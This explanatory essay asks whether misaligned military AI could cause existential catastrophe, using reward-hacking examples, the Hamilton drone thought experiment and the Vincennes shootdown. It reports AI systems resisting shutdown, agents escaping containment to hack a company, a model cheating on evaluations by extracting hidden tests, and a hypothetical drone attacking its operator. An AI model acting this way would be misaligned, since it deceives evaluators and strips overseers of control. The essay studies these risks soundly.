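# Could misaligned military AI cause an existential catastrophe?

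## What the question compares

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence pursue what its makers intend. Many alignment researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could permanently take control from humanity or wipe it out. Armed forces have used weapons that steer themselves to a target since the Second World War, but most of what they use is far simpler than the systems alignment researchers have in mind. The gun that defends a warship against missiles, for example, cannot persuade or deceive anyone. It can kill people by mistake, but it is much less obvious whether machines of that sort could cause a disaster as large as the one alignment researchers fear, or whether they would do so for the same reasons.

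Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, found that research on AI and global catastrophe had mostly looked at advanced future systems from outside the defence sector and had paid little attention to current and near-term military AI.

### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic use in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* sorted disasters by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A recession in one country is local and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal because it destroys a people or permanently cripples it. An existential catastrophe is both global and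 terminal. Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk*, also covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development.

The second half of the definition matters for war, which could be existential without killing everyone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use a definition similar to Bostrom's, from the philosopher Toby Ord, and note that it includes unrecoverable collapse, stagnation and dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that the notion is not completely clear, and asks, among other things, whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. The choice could determine whether a borderline case counts. If the survivors of a nuclear war had a slim chance of rebuilding, they would have lost most of the future's expected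 value, but perhaps none of its potential.

A global catastrophe kills at least millions of people across several regions, but humanity can recover from it. Researchers set different minimums. According to Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put the minimum at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They thought that 10,000 deaths, from a major earthquake or an act of nuclear terrorism, might not qualify. Maas and colleagues chose a threshold between those figures, requiring at least one million deaths across at least several regions, within minutes to several years. They went lower than 10 million because most scenarios that interest researchers in this field kill hundreds of millions, whereas military AI produces scenarios with hundreds of thousands or a few million deaths, which are harder to classify.

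Both thresholds are far below extinction. One million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. The Second World War passed both thresholds several times over, and humanity recovered. A death toll alone therefore cannot show that a catastrophe is existential. Even if military AI could kill ten million people, it would not follow that it could cause the permanent loss of humanity's future.

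### Four families of military AI

Military AI is a loose collection of techniques that armed forces use for very different purposes. Most of those relevant to catastrophe fall into four families.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The oldest example that Maas and colleagues give is the acoustic homing torpedo of the Second World War, which steered itself towards the noise of a ship. Few people would now call its mechanism artificial intelligence, but humans played no further part after firing it.

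Missile defence and early warning are another family. Early-warning systems detect and report attacks, and missile defences also shoot at what they detect. For years, dozens of countries have protected their warships with close-in weapon systems, last-resort cannons that can automatically track and fire at an incoming missile because a human gunner would be too slow. These cannons are also autonomous weapons, so the families overlap. They are a good test case for the arguments below, where they are called missile interceptors.

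Decision-support systems assess a situation or propose options to a human who decides. During the first Gulf War, the United States planned and scheduled its logistics with a program named DART. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had paid back thirty years of investment in AI. Such uses are typical. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Maas and colleagues quote, expected most military algorithms to go into areas away from the battlefield, such as logistics and training.

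Cyber agents are programs that find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or defend against such attacks, with little supervision. The best-known public example is civilian. In mid-2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI realised what they had done only afterwards. Unlike the torpedo, the cannon and the logistics planner, agents like these run on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which people can use for many tasks they weren't specifically built for.

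### Narrow, general and strategically aware

A narrow system is AI for one task or a small set of tasks, such as classifying targets or intercepting missiles. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system that could match or surpass humans across many or all domains. The terms for systems between these two are less precise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) objects that the usual contrast between narrow and general AI confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them, and he uses three properties instead.

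Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real environment. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

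A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans superbly but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game. Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. He also imagines a specialised system that excels at one kind of scientific research and understands its strategic situation, but has no skill in hacking or persuasion. Military planning is a likely place for such a combination, and Carlsmith lists military objectives among those for which people will want machines with a broad understanding of what is going on. A program that only plans naval campaigns may still need a model of governments and commanders, including its own.

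### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

Suppose that a ship's missile interceptor shoots down an airliner. This is a malfunction if the radar gave a false speed and the software applied a sensible rule to bad data. It is misalignment if every part worked but the system pursued something other than what the people responsible for it intended. For example, the makers might have defined a target as any fast object that approaches the ship and sends no friendly signal. The airliner would fit that definition, and the system would destroy something its makers never wanted it to attack. It is misuse if an officer or an intruder deliberately turned the weapon on the aircraft.

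Carlsmith uses a share-trading program to distinguish the first two cases. If the program aims to make money and loses it through a wrong forecast, its behaviour is unintended, but the fault is in its competence, not its objective. Misaligned behaviour tends to look competent, and he compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down. Such a missile hardly plans at all, however. By Carlsmith's standard a thermostat does not plan, and a simple heat-seeking missile has more in common with a thermostat than with AlphaGo. He admits he has no rigorous way to attribute a given failure to objectives rather than to something else, and for simple weapons the attribution often depends on how one describes the design.

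AI can also do harm in ways that these three labels don't cover. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss another category, structural risk, which they take from the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. It covers harm that comes from the way a technology changes its surroundings. For example, a weapon that works exactly as intended can set off an arms race.

### The standard argument and the missile interceptor

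Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest statement of the case for existential risk from misaligned AI. His argument has six premises about the world up to 2070. The first two are that people will be able to build systems with all three of the properties he specifies, and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that causes, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The last two are that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and raised it to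 more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condensed the argument into four premises:

1. Sufficient capability: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk.
2. Misaligned goals: some of these systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Power-seeking: some capable, misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
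4. Permanent disempowerment: their power-seeking will disempower humanity for good, which is an existential catastrophe.

Her version has no separate premise about incentives. It also replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. A system could have this ability without understanding how to gain power over anyone, so Carlsmith's property is more useful for judging weapons.

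Carlsmith's standard for sufficient capability does not require a system to match humans at everything, and smaller systems working together can meet it. He sketches a company that automates its chief executive with one program to generate plans, one to predict how much they would earn, one to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and others to carry out the pieces. The combination is strategically aware, though no single component need be. The premise therefore requires strategic awareness somewhere in the whole, but not one general system. A missile interceptor does not meet the premise. It beats any human gunner, and it may even plan in a thin sense, if it predicts a missile's path and picks the moment to fire. But it has no model of its operators or of the war around it, and its one skill would not help anyone run a country. A network that joined sensors, planning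 software and weapons from several commands might come closer to meeting the premise than any of its parts.

By contrast, a system can have misaligned goals without being general or strategically aware. Hadshar distinguishes two ways this can happen. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges afterwards. She judged the evidence for specification gaming strong. One of her examples is a narrow healthcare screening program, deployed in 2019, that used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the program rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. For goal misgeneralisation she found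 only demonstrations and no real-world harm, possibly because it requires more goal-directed systems than existed at the time. The interceptor meets this premise through specification gaming, since any difference between fitting the target profile and being a hostile missile is enough.

The premise about power-seeking excludes narrow systems. Power-seeking here means active, unintended efforts to gain or keep power because of a flaw in the system's objectives. The reason to expect it is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a planner that understands this has a reason to seek them. The reasoning applies only to a system that can see the connection, and Carlsmith restricts the hypothesis to systems with all three of his properties. He contrasts them with an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its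 objectives, cuts power to one of two towns during certain storms. This AI is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it does not hack into other computers or resist its operators, and he does not see it as a threat to humanity's whole future.

Simple systems do show something like resource-grabbing. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, the agents learned to seize and lock down the blocks and ramps in their arena, although nobody rewarded them for touching those objects. The behaviour stayed inside the arena because nothing outside it existed for the agents. An interceptor is limited in the same way. It protects itself in a sense by destroying missiles that would sink the ship it stands on, but its makers intended that, and it does nothing to stop a sailor from turning it off.

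The evidence on this premise has changed since 2023, when Hadshar knew of no convincing case of power-seeking by an AI system in the real world. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported tests in which some models broke laws and disobeyed direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced. In 2026 the OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked another company, and both actions are on Carlsmith's list of what power-seeking might look like. Some of those agents were cheating on impossible tasks, though, so they may have been aiming for little more than a pass. All of these were general-purpose models, so the evidence doesn't make power-seeking by a missile interceptor any more plausible.

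The last premise is the hardest to satisfy. For humanity to lose power permanently to AI, some system or group of systems must keep that power indefinitely against people who want it back. This takes strategic awareness and a wide range of skills, whether in one general system or spread across many specialised ones. A single-purpose weapon such as an interceptor could not do it alone. But extinction and unrecoverable collapse are also existential catastrophes, and neither requires AI to end up in charge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for indirect routes, in which narrow AI makes some other danger, such as nuclear war, more likely.

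Carlsmith explains alignment researchers' focus on power-seeking by arguing that other failures are easier to contain. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. This is convincing for the electrical grid, but it assumes that people have given the system only modest power and that they have time to react. If a system's mistake can lead a government to launch nuclear weapons, its errors can do enormous damage, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. Most of the disagreement about narrow military AI is about whether those two conditions hold.

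### Three senses of "the same risk"

People who ask whether military AI poses the same risk as a misaligned advanced system may be asking whether it could fail in the same way, by pursuing the wrong thing when people cannot correct it in time. They may also be asking whether it could follow the same path to disaster, from misaligned goals through power-seeking to human disempowerment. Or they may only care whether it could lead to the same outcome, an existential catastrophe by any route. A missile interceptor can fail in the same way but cannot follow the same path. Whether it could lead to the same outcome depends on what follows from its mistake, and a wrong shot at a nuclear-armed rival in a crisis is far more dangerous than one over an empty sea. An aligned weapon that obeys an order to start a nuclear war might share only the outcome.

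The early dispute over autonomous weapons mixed these senses. It took place largely among effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI. In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than a hundred experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Bogosian replied in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that effective altruists should not spend effort on the cause. On the path, he argued that a superintelligent system seeking power would have so many other means, from social manipulation to biotechnology, that a stock of robot weapons would make little difference to it. On war, he expected armies to replace soldiers only with machines that avoid errors at least as well. He granted that machines react faster and could make violence break out sooner, but he thought clashes between them would be easier to settle, since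 a government can accept compensation for lost machinery but not for lost soldiers.

One reader answered by pointing to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms drove prices down by about 10 per cent within minutes and the market recovered in less than an hour. This reader imagined a military equivalent in which American and Chinese autonomous weapons started a war by mistake that ended just as quickly and left 100 million people dead. Bogosian objected that this would require automating every level of command up to that of a whole theatre of war. Another reader doubted that such automation would need general intelligence, since several fairly narrow machines might together do a commander's work, and added that nobody should then count on the machines having a moral compass. Nobody in the exchange described a machine trying to seize power, and 100 million deaths would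 be a global catastrophe but not by itself an existential one.

Three years later the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued the opposite in the Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He listed parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI, including arms races, secrecy, unpredictability and loss of control. He also remarked that in both cases early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. These parallels concern the kind of failure to expect and the value of practice in governing it. Aguirre also argued that some anti-personnel weapons could become cheap weapons of mass destruction.

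Aguirre's weightiest argument is that autonomous weapons could make a large nuclear war more likely. He reckoned that such a war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million, far more than the number of lives the weapons could save by replacing soldiers. The calculation is sound, but it rests on an assumed increase of a tenth. Aguirre gives reasons why the chance might rise, chiefly that weapons designed to be unpredictable to an enemy would react to each other too fast for people to step in, but he has no measurement of how much it would rise. Since he counts expected deaths, his conclusion would hold even if humanity recovered from every such war.

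Aguirre also considered only physically armed systems, excluding cyberweapons and software that helps humans make decisions. He noted that he knew of nobody who wanted to ban automated defences on ships. Maas and colleagues later judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because of the cost of making enough of them. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

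## Misspecified goals in military systems

The makers of a missile interceptor write its goal by hand, as a rule about what counts as a target. Many newer systems learn their behaviour instead, and their developers usually have to express the goal as a number for the system to increase. That number nearly always leaves out part of the military purpose, and the omission matters more as the system gets better at increasing the number.

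### From an intention to a score

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes using this method at the US Army Research Laboratory to train what it calls an artificial commander. In the scenario, a brigade called the Blue Force had to cross a river valley, defeat the Red Force and control certain ground.

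The researchers first had to find events that the simulator could register, such as a unit crossing the valley or being destroyed, and then assign points to each. The program gained 10 points for crossing the valley or destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating or losing a Blue unit. Training then pushed the program towards the behaviour with the highest total.

A score based on selected events omits whatever its designers do not count, and this one includes nothing about civilians or surrender. Assigning points to the events also sets trade-offs between them, which a real commander might reject. In this score, one Blue unit is worth exactly one Red unit. In a second version, on a military simulator called OpSim, losing a friendly unit subtracted 1 point, and each kilometre from the destination subtracted 0.01 points at every time step. A force ten kilometres from its destination therefore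 lost as many points by waiting ten steps as by losing a unit.

Optimisation exploits any gap between the score and the intention. One can think of a plan's score as its true worth plus an error. A program that compares ten plans will probably choose a fairly good one, but a program that compares ten million may find a few with enormous errors in their favour, and it will choose one of those. *Law Informs Code* (2022) cites a finding that more capable agents can earn a higher reward on the proxy, or stand-in measure, while doing worse at the true goal.

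This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI it produces specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes an example of reward hacking from simulated combat. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units had shields that grew back, and the agents learned to let those shields recover and shoot at them again instead of finishing the units off.

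### A strike planner

Suppose an air force trains a program to nominate bombing targets and gives it one point for every valid target hit. Plan A lists 100 targets, 95 per cent of them valid. Plan B lists 400, 70 per cent of them valid. Aircraft hit every listed target, and the commander counts each wrong strike as minus five points.

| Plan | Valid hits (the planner's score) | Wrong strikes | Value to the commander |
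|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 95 − 25 = 70 |
| B | 280 | 120 | 280 − 600 = −320 |

The planner picks plan B, although the commander would rather call off the bombing than carry out that plan. The planner may correctly estimate that 30 per cent of the targets in plan B are wrong, but leaving them out would not raise its score.

Adding a target with probability *p* of being valid raises the planner's expected score by *p*. It changes the commander's expected value by *p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 5, which is negative when *p* is below five-sixths (about 83 per cent). The commander would therefore leave out targets below that threshold, even though the planner's expected score rises with every target for which *p* is above zero.

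Subtracting points for wrong strikes would fix this only if the designers set the penalty roughly right. With a penalty of one point per wrong strike, plan B still wins by 160 to 90. Plan A scores higher only when the penalty exceeds about 1.6 points. Rewarding precision alone would cause the opposite problem, because the planner would score best by nominating one certain target and ignoring the rest.

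Analysts also have to decide which hits were valid. If they record a strike as valid unless they find evidence against it, the planner will score best on targets where evidence is scarce. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot claw. People watched the claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object, and it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

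Plan B's 120 wrong strikes would be a disaster for the people they hit, but they would fall far short of a global catastrophe. The damage a planner with this fault could do depends on what it can nominate and how many of its plans people approve before they notice the fault.

### The right score and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the score rewards exactly what a system's makers want. For example, a drone that escorts supply convoys might earn a point for every minute it keeps the convoy in sight. If the convoy stays on the road in every training run, following the road earns just as many points as following the convoy, so the drone may learn the wrong goal. When the drivers later turn off across a field to avoid an ambush, such a drone would continue along the empty road, still steering skilfully around obstacles.

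The two faults need different checks. The designers of the strike planner could discover their mistake by reading its plans during training, and could then change the scoring. The designers of the drone would see good behaviour and full marks, so they would have to anticipate that convoys might leave the road, and train or test the drone on such cases.

Misgeneralisation is also the less well documented of the two, so the main reason to expect it in weapons is that war differs so much from the conditions in which the AI is trained.

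### Why war makes both more likely

Armed forces have little real combat to learn from. Goecks and colleagues trained their OpSim commander on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, far more than any army has fought. A program trained this way also learns whatever the simulator gets wrong about war. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, programs flew simulated F-16 fighters, and the winner, made by Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. But it had perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020), which no pilot has in real combat.

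Enemies change the conditions on purpose. An opponent who works out which clues a targeting system relies on can hide or fake them. The strike planner's 95 per cent precision would then describe how it performed before the enemy adapted. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) examines this weakness in trained command agents, again using StarCraft II to model the conflict.

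Much of what a good commander does is also hard to score. Proportionality, for example, requires an attacker to weigh the threat from a target against the harm that an attack might cause. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats this as a judgement that depends on the situation and will usually involve some form of human control. Restraint is even harder to score, because a decision not to strike leaves no hit to count, and its benefit may be that a war doesn't spread.

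Armed forces could reduce these difficulties by testing systems for longer and fielding them more slowly. However, Maas and colleagues found that many militaries lacked clear ethics or safety standards for buying and developing AI. The American Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, has told its commanders to hurry. In its January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also ties future funding mainly to measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Both measures are also proxies, so a planner that fills its lists with doubtful targets could score well on them.

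### Cases from combat training

Clear published cases of reward hacking in military systems are hard to find. Much of the relevant work is probably secret, and researchers who notice a loophole may fix it without reporting it. In the most explicit case, from early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, an AI commander exploited a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. They warn that this kind of exploitation often goes unnoticed during training until someone carefully examines what the program has learned.

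Their second worry had more to do with the score than with the simulator. Their trained programs would sacrifice units whenever that led to a higher total, even where a human commander might refuse. The researchers tried to discourage this with the penalty for lost units, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. It did have some success. In OpSim, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts.

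Research on air combat offers indirect evidence, because many of the scoring systems include rules to discourage behaviour that the designers did not want. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives the final reward for shooting an opponent down with a missile and withholds it for ramming. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the penalty for leaving the combat area so high that an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then crosses the boundary ends up with a negative score. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program learning to engage the enemy loses 5 points for crashing or being shot down and 0.1 for each shot, so losing the aircraft carries the same penalty as firing fifty shots. These numbers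 may be sensible for a simulation, but they also show how much depends on the designers foreseeing each bad solution and penalising it by the right amount.

It is not always clear whether a program that exploits a quirk in its opponent is cheating. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a program beat a simulated opponent that had a built-in rule to climb whenever it fell below 1,000 metres. The program lured the opponent down to that height and attacked as it climbed. The paper rightly presents this as a clever tactic, but it might be useless against a pilot with different habits.

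The winner of AlphaDogfight is a similar case. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on, partly because an aircraft that destroys another at close range can fly into the debris. The makers may have left that danger out of the score or the simulation, or the tactic may be reasonable for an aircraft with nobody in it.

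All these cases come from simulations, and few of the programs were strong enough to plan a war. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) found that reinforcement learning worked in small combat scenarios but often did badly in larger ones, and had not yet surpassed human or scripted players in complex wargaming simulations. Goecks and colleagues did beat such players in a few cases. A weak optimiser is less likely to find a disastrous loophole, which may be one reason the published cases are so mild.

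### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known example of a misspecified military goal is a simulated drone test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023, in terms that made it sound real. In PolitiFact's summary of his account, a drone was assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. It had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. The trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to control it.

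The story spread quickly. On 2 June 2023 the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Gizmodo Australia quoted him as adding that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

In one thought experiment, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites and loses none for killing its operator, who can refuse permission to strike. Each refusal keeps the drone from earning points, so it would score higher without the operator. Forbidding it to kill the operator doesn't remove the incentive to stop the refusals, so the drone's best option becomes the next easiest way to do so, such as destroying the communications tower that transmits them. The drone would not need to understand any of this. If it happened to hit the tower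 in a simulation and then scored more points, training would reinforce the shot.

The plot also depends on choices that a competent designer would be unlikely to make. The drone has to treat silence as permission to fire. If it needed a definite yes, it would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link. The simulator must also contain an operator and a tower that the drone can destroy, and the trainers must have set no penalty for attacking either. The story is not evidence of how often such designs occur or whether any real drone has behaved like this. Hamilton's description of it as "plausible" should carry about as much weight as any other expert opinion.

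### Reward hacking in recent models

Better evidence comes from civilian software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from specification gaming after release, when a model exploits flaws in a user's task. It cites a 2025 report by Sydney Von Arx of such behaviour in realistic programming tasks, mainly by OpenAI's o3 model. That report released only three tasks, while the newer paper tests models in eight settings, five of which do not involve coding.

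In June 2026 METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged some cheating in its own documentation.

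The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR usually estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three robust. An air force that judged a strike planner by its hit record could face the same uncertainty, and it would have more trouble spotting the cheating because it would lack the known answer that a programming test has.

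METR cautions that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR said it changed no conclusions as a result. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might only have learned to hide it.

The GPT-5.6 Sol result is relevant to narrow systems, even though the model is general-purpose and passing a programming test is different from choosing a target. It suggests that reward hacking may not disappear as programs become more advanced. A strike planner would come from the same kind of training process, which reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score.

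### Are these just reliability faults?

An engineer might reply that armed forces already deal with this problem, since weapons have always had bad requirements and untested conditions, and safety engineers have methods for finding both. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, takes roughly this approach. It argues that safety failures are a present risk, and that military systems should meet the same standard as other safety-critical equipment and be assessed against specific claims about their intended use.

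This view has considerable merit, because each of the 120 wrong strikes in plan B begins with a mistaken identification, and a better classifier would reduce their number. If it raised plan B's precision to 90 per cent, the plan would be worth 160 to the commander, more than plan A. Misgeneralisation also resembles the old engineering problem of using a machine outside the conditions in which it was tested.

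But reliability work usually aims to make a system do its assigned job more consistently, which does not help when the job itself is wrong. Suppose engineers improve the planner's search so that it finds 800 targets with a precision of 60 per cent. Its score rises from 280 to 480, while the value to the commander falls from −320 to −1,120. Any test that uses the same score will record an improvement. Using many copies of the planner will not average out the mistakes, because the score rewards each copy for adding doubtful targets.

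Testers who did not design the score need to check it against what commanders want, and to keep checking as the system improves. A good safety engineer might do this anyway, so the objection is right that the problem needs no new discipline. But more dependable machines will not solve it.

### Is an obedient weapon aligned?

The other objection is that goals matter but alignment is the wrong thing to ask for. If a commander wants to destroy a city and the weapon destroys it, the weapon is aligned in the terminology used here, because it did what he intended, and the harm is misuse. Similarly, if a commander counted a wrong strike as minus one, he would prefer plan B, and the strike planner would be aligned if it chose that plan for him, even though the same 120 strikes would go wrong.

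One answer is to broaden the definition of alignment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment in military AI as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set, including lawful orders and avoiding harm to civilians. Under that definition, a weapon that obeys an unlawful order is misaligned. This helps when one officer breaks the rules of his own armed forces, since other people are also responsible for the weapon, but not when the government itself wants an atrocity and writes the rules to allow it.

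It can be hard to tell whether a military AI system has a misspecified goal or is doing what its commanders want. The AI Now Institute says that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that automate target selection in Gaza, have led to many civilian deaths and were allegedly used without any validation of their reliability. The deaths could reflect misidentified targets, a score that gave too little weight to civilian lives, or commanders who knowingly accepted the toll. These explanations call for different remedies, but the public cannot see the evaluations that might help distinguish them.

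The objection is correct about the meaning of the word, and that meaning limits what alignment can achieve. Aligning a weapon removes only the harm that its commanders did not intend. Even if a state fixed the strike planner's score perfectly, it would still have to decide how many wrong strikes to accept for each valid one.

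## Loss of control over military systems

The danger from a misaligned military system also depends on whether people keep control of it, because it does lasting damage only if they fail to stop it. For example, a commander who notices that the strike planner is filling its lists with doubtful targets can stop using it.

### Four ways to lose control

People have lost control of a system when they can no longer foresee, interrupt, recall or correct what it does in time to matter. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar standard for defence, and adds that meeting it doesn't require proof that the machine meant to defy anyone.

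People fail to foresee how a system will behave in conditions its makers did not plan for, as when an escort drone follows an empty road after its convoy has turned off.

Human operators fail to interrupt a military system when it acts faster than they can respond. A sailor beside a missile interceptor has an off switch, but the switch is useless if the interceptor fires before he has understood the screen. As Eurasia Review points out, he has to detect the problem, decide what to do, give the order and confirm that it worked, all before the harm occurs.

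Operators cannot recall a system that is out of reach, such as a torpedo after launch. Software can get out of reach too. In one article's hypothetical example, an operator withdraws a logistics program's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the withdrawal. But the program has already delegated part of the work to another program, which keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

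Finally, a system may resist correction. It might hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or disable the people in charge. Only resistance requires strategic awareness, because the system must understand what its operators could do to it. A simpler machine might learn a single trick by chance. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, for example, could learn in a simulator to shoot at the communications tower, but it could not counter a second transmitter or stop engineers from rewriting its software after it landed.

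The other failures can happen with very simple weapons. A landmine contains no software, yet the soldiers who bury it cannot foresee who will step on it or stop it from exploding when someone does.

Alignment researchers fear resistance to correction most because it may never end. A runaway torpedo runs out of fuel, but a system that resists correction can use any power it gains to resist further, so a temporary loss of control could become permanent. The AI agents that took unauthorised actions in 2026 are closer to such a system than any torpedo is, but they ran on general-purpose models.

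Designers might even want a weapon to resist some orders. Aguirre observes that a weapon able to refuse an illegal order would be harder to control, while one that always obeys removes a barrier to such orders that human soldiers can provide.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers could track many aircraft at once. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and had not mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

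The crew reported something different. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, which civilian and military planes shared. After the airliner had left, the equipment kept querying the area around the runway until someone moved its setting by hand.

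As the airliner approached, another sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Captain Rogers on air defence passed these reports on without checking his own screen. Rogers then turned the firing key. Two medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested that the sailor was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected information that contradicted this.

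The crew had very little time to find the mistake. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

The machine did make checking harder, because the large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider adding an indicator for "ascending" or "descending". Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive, but General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

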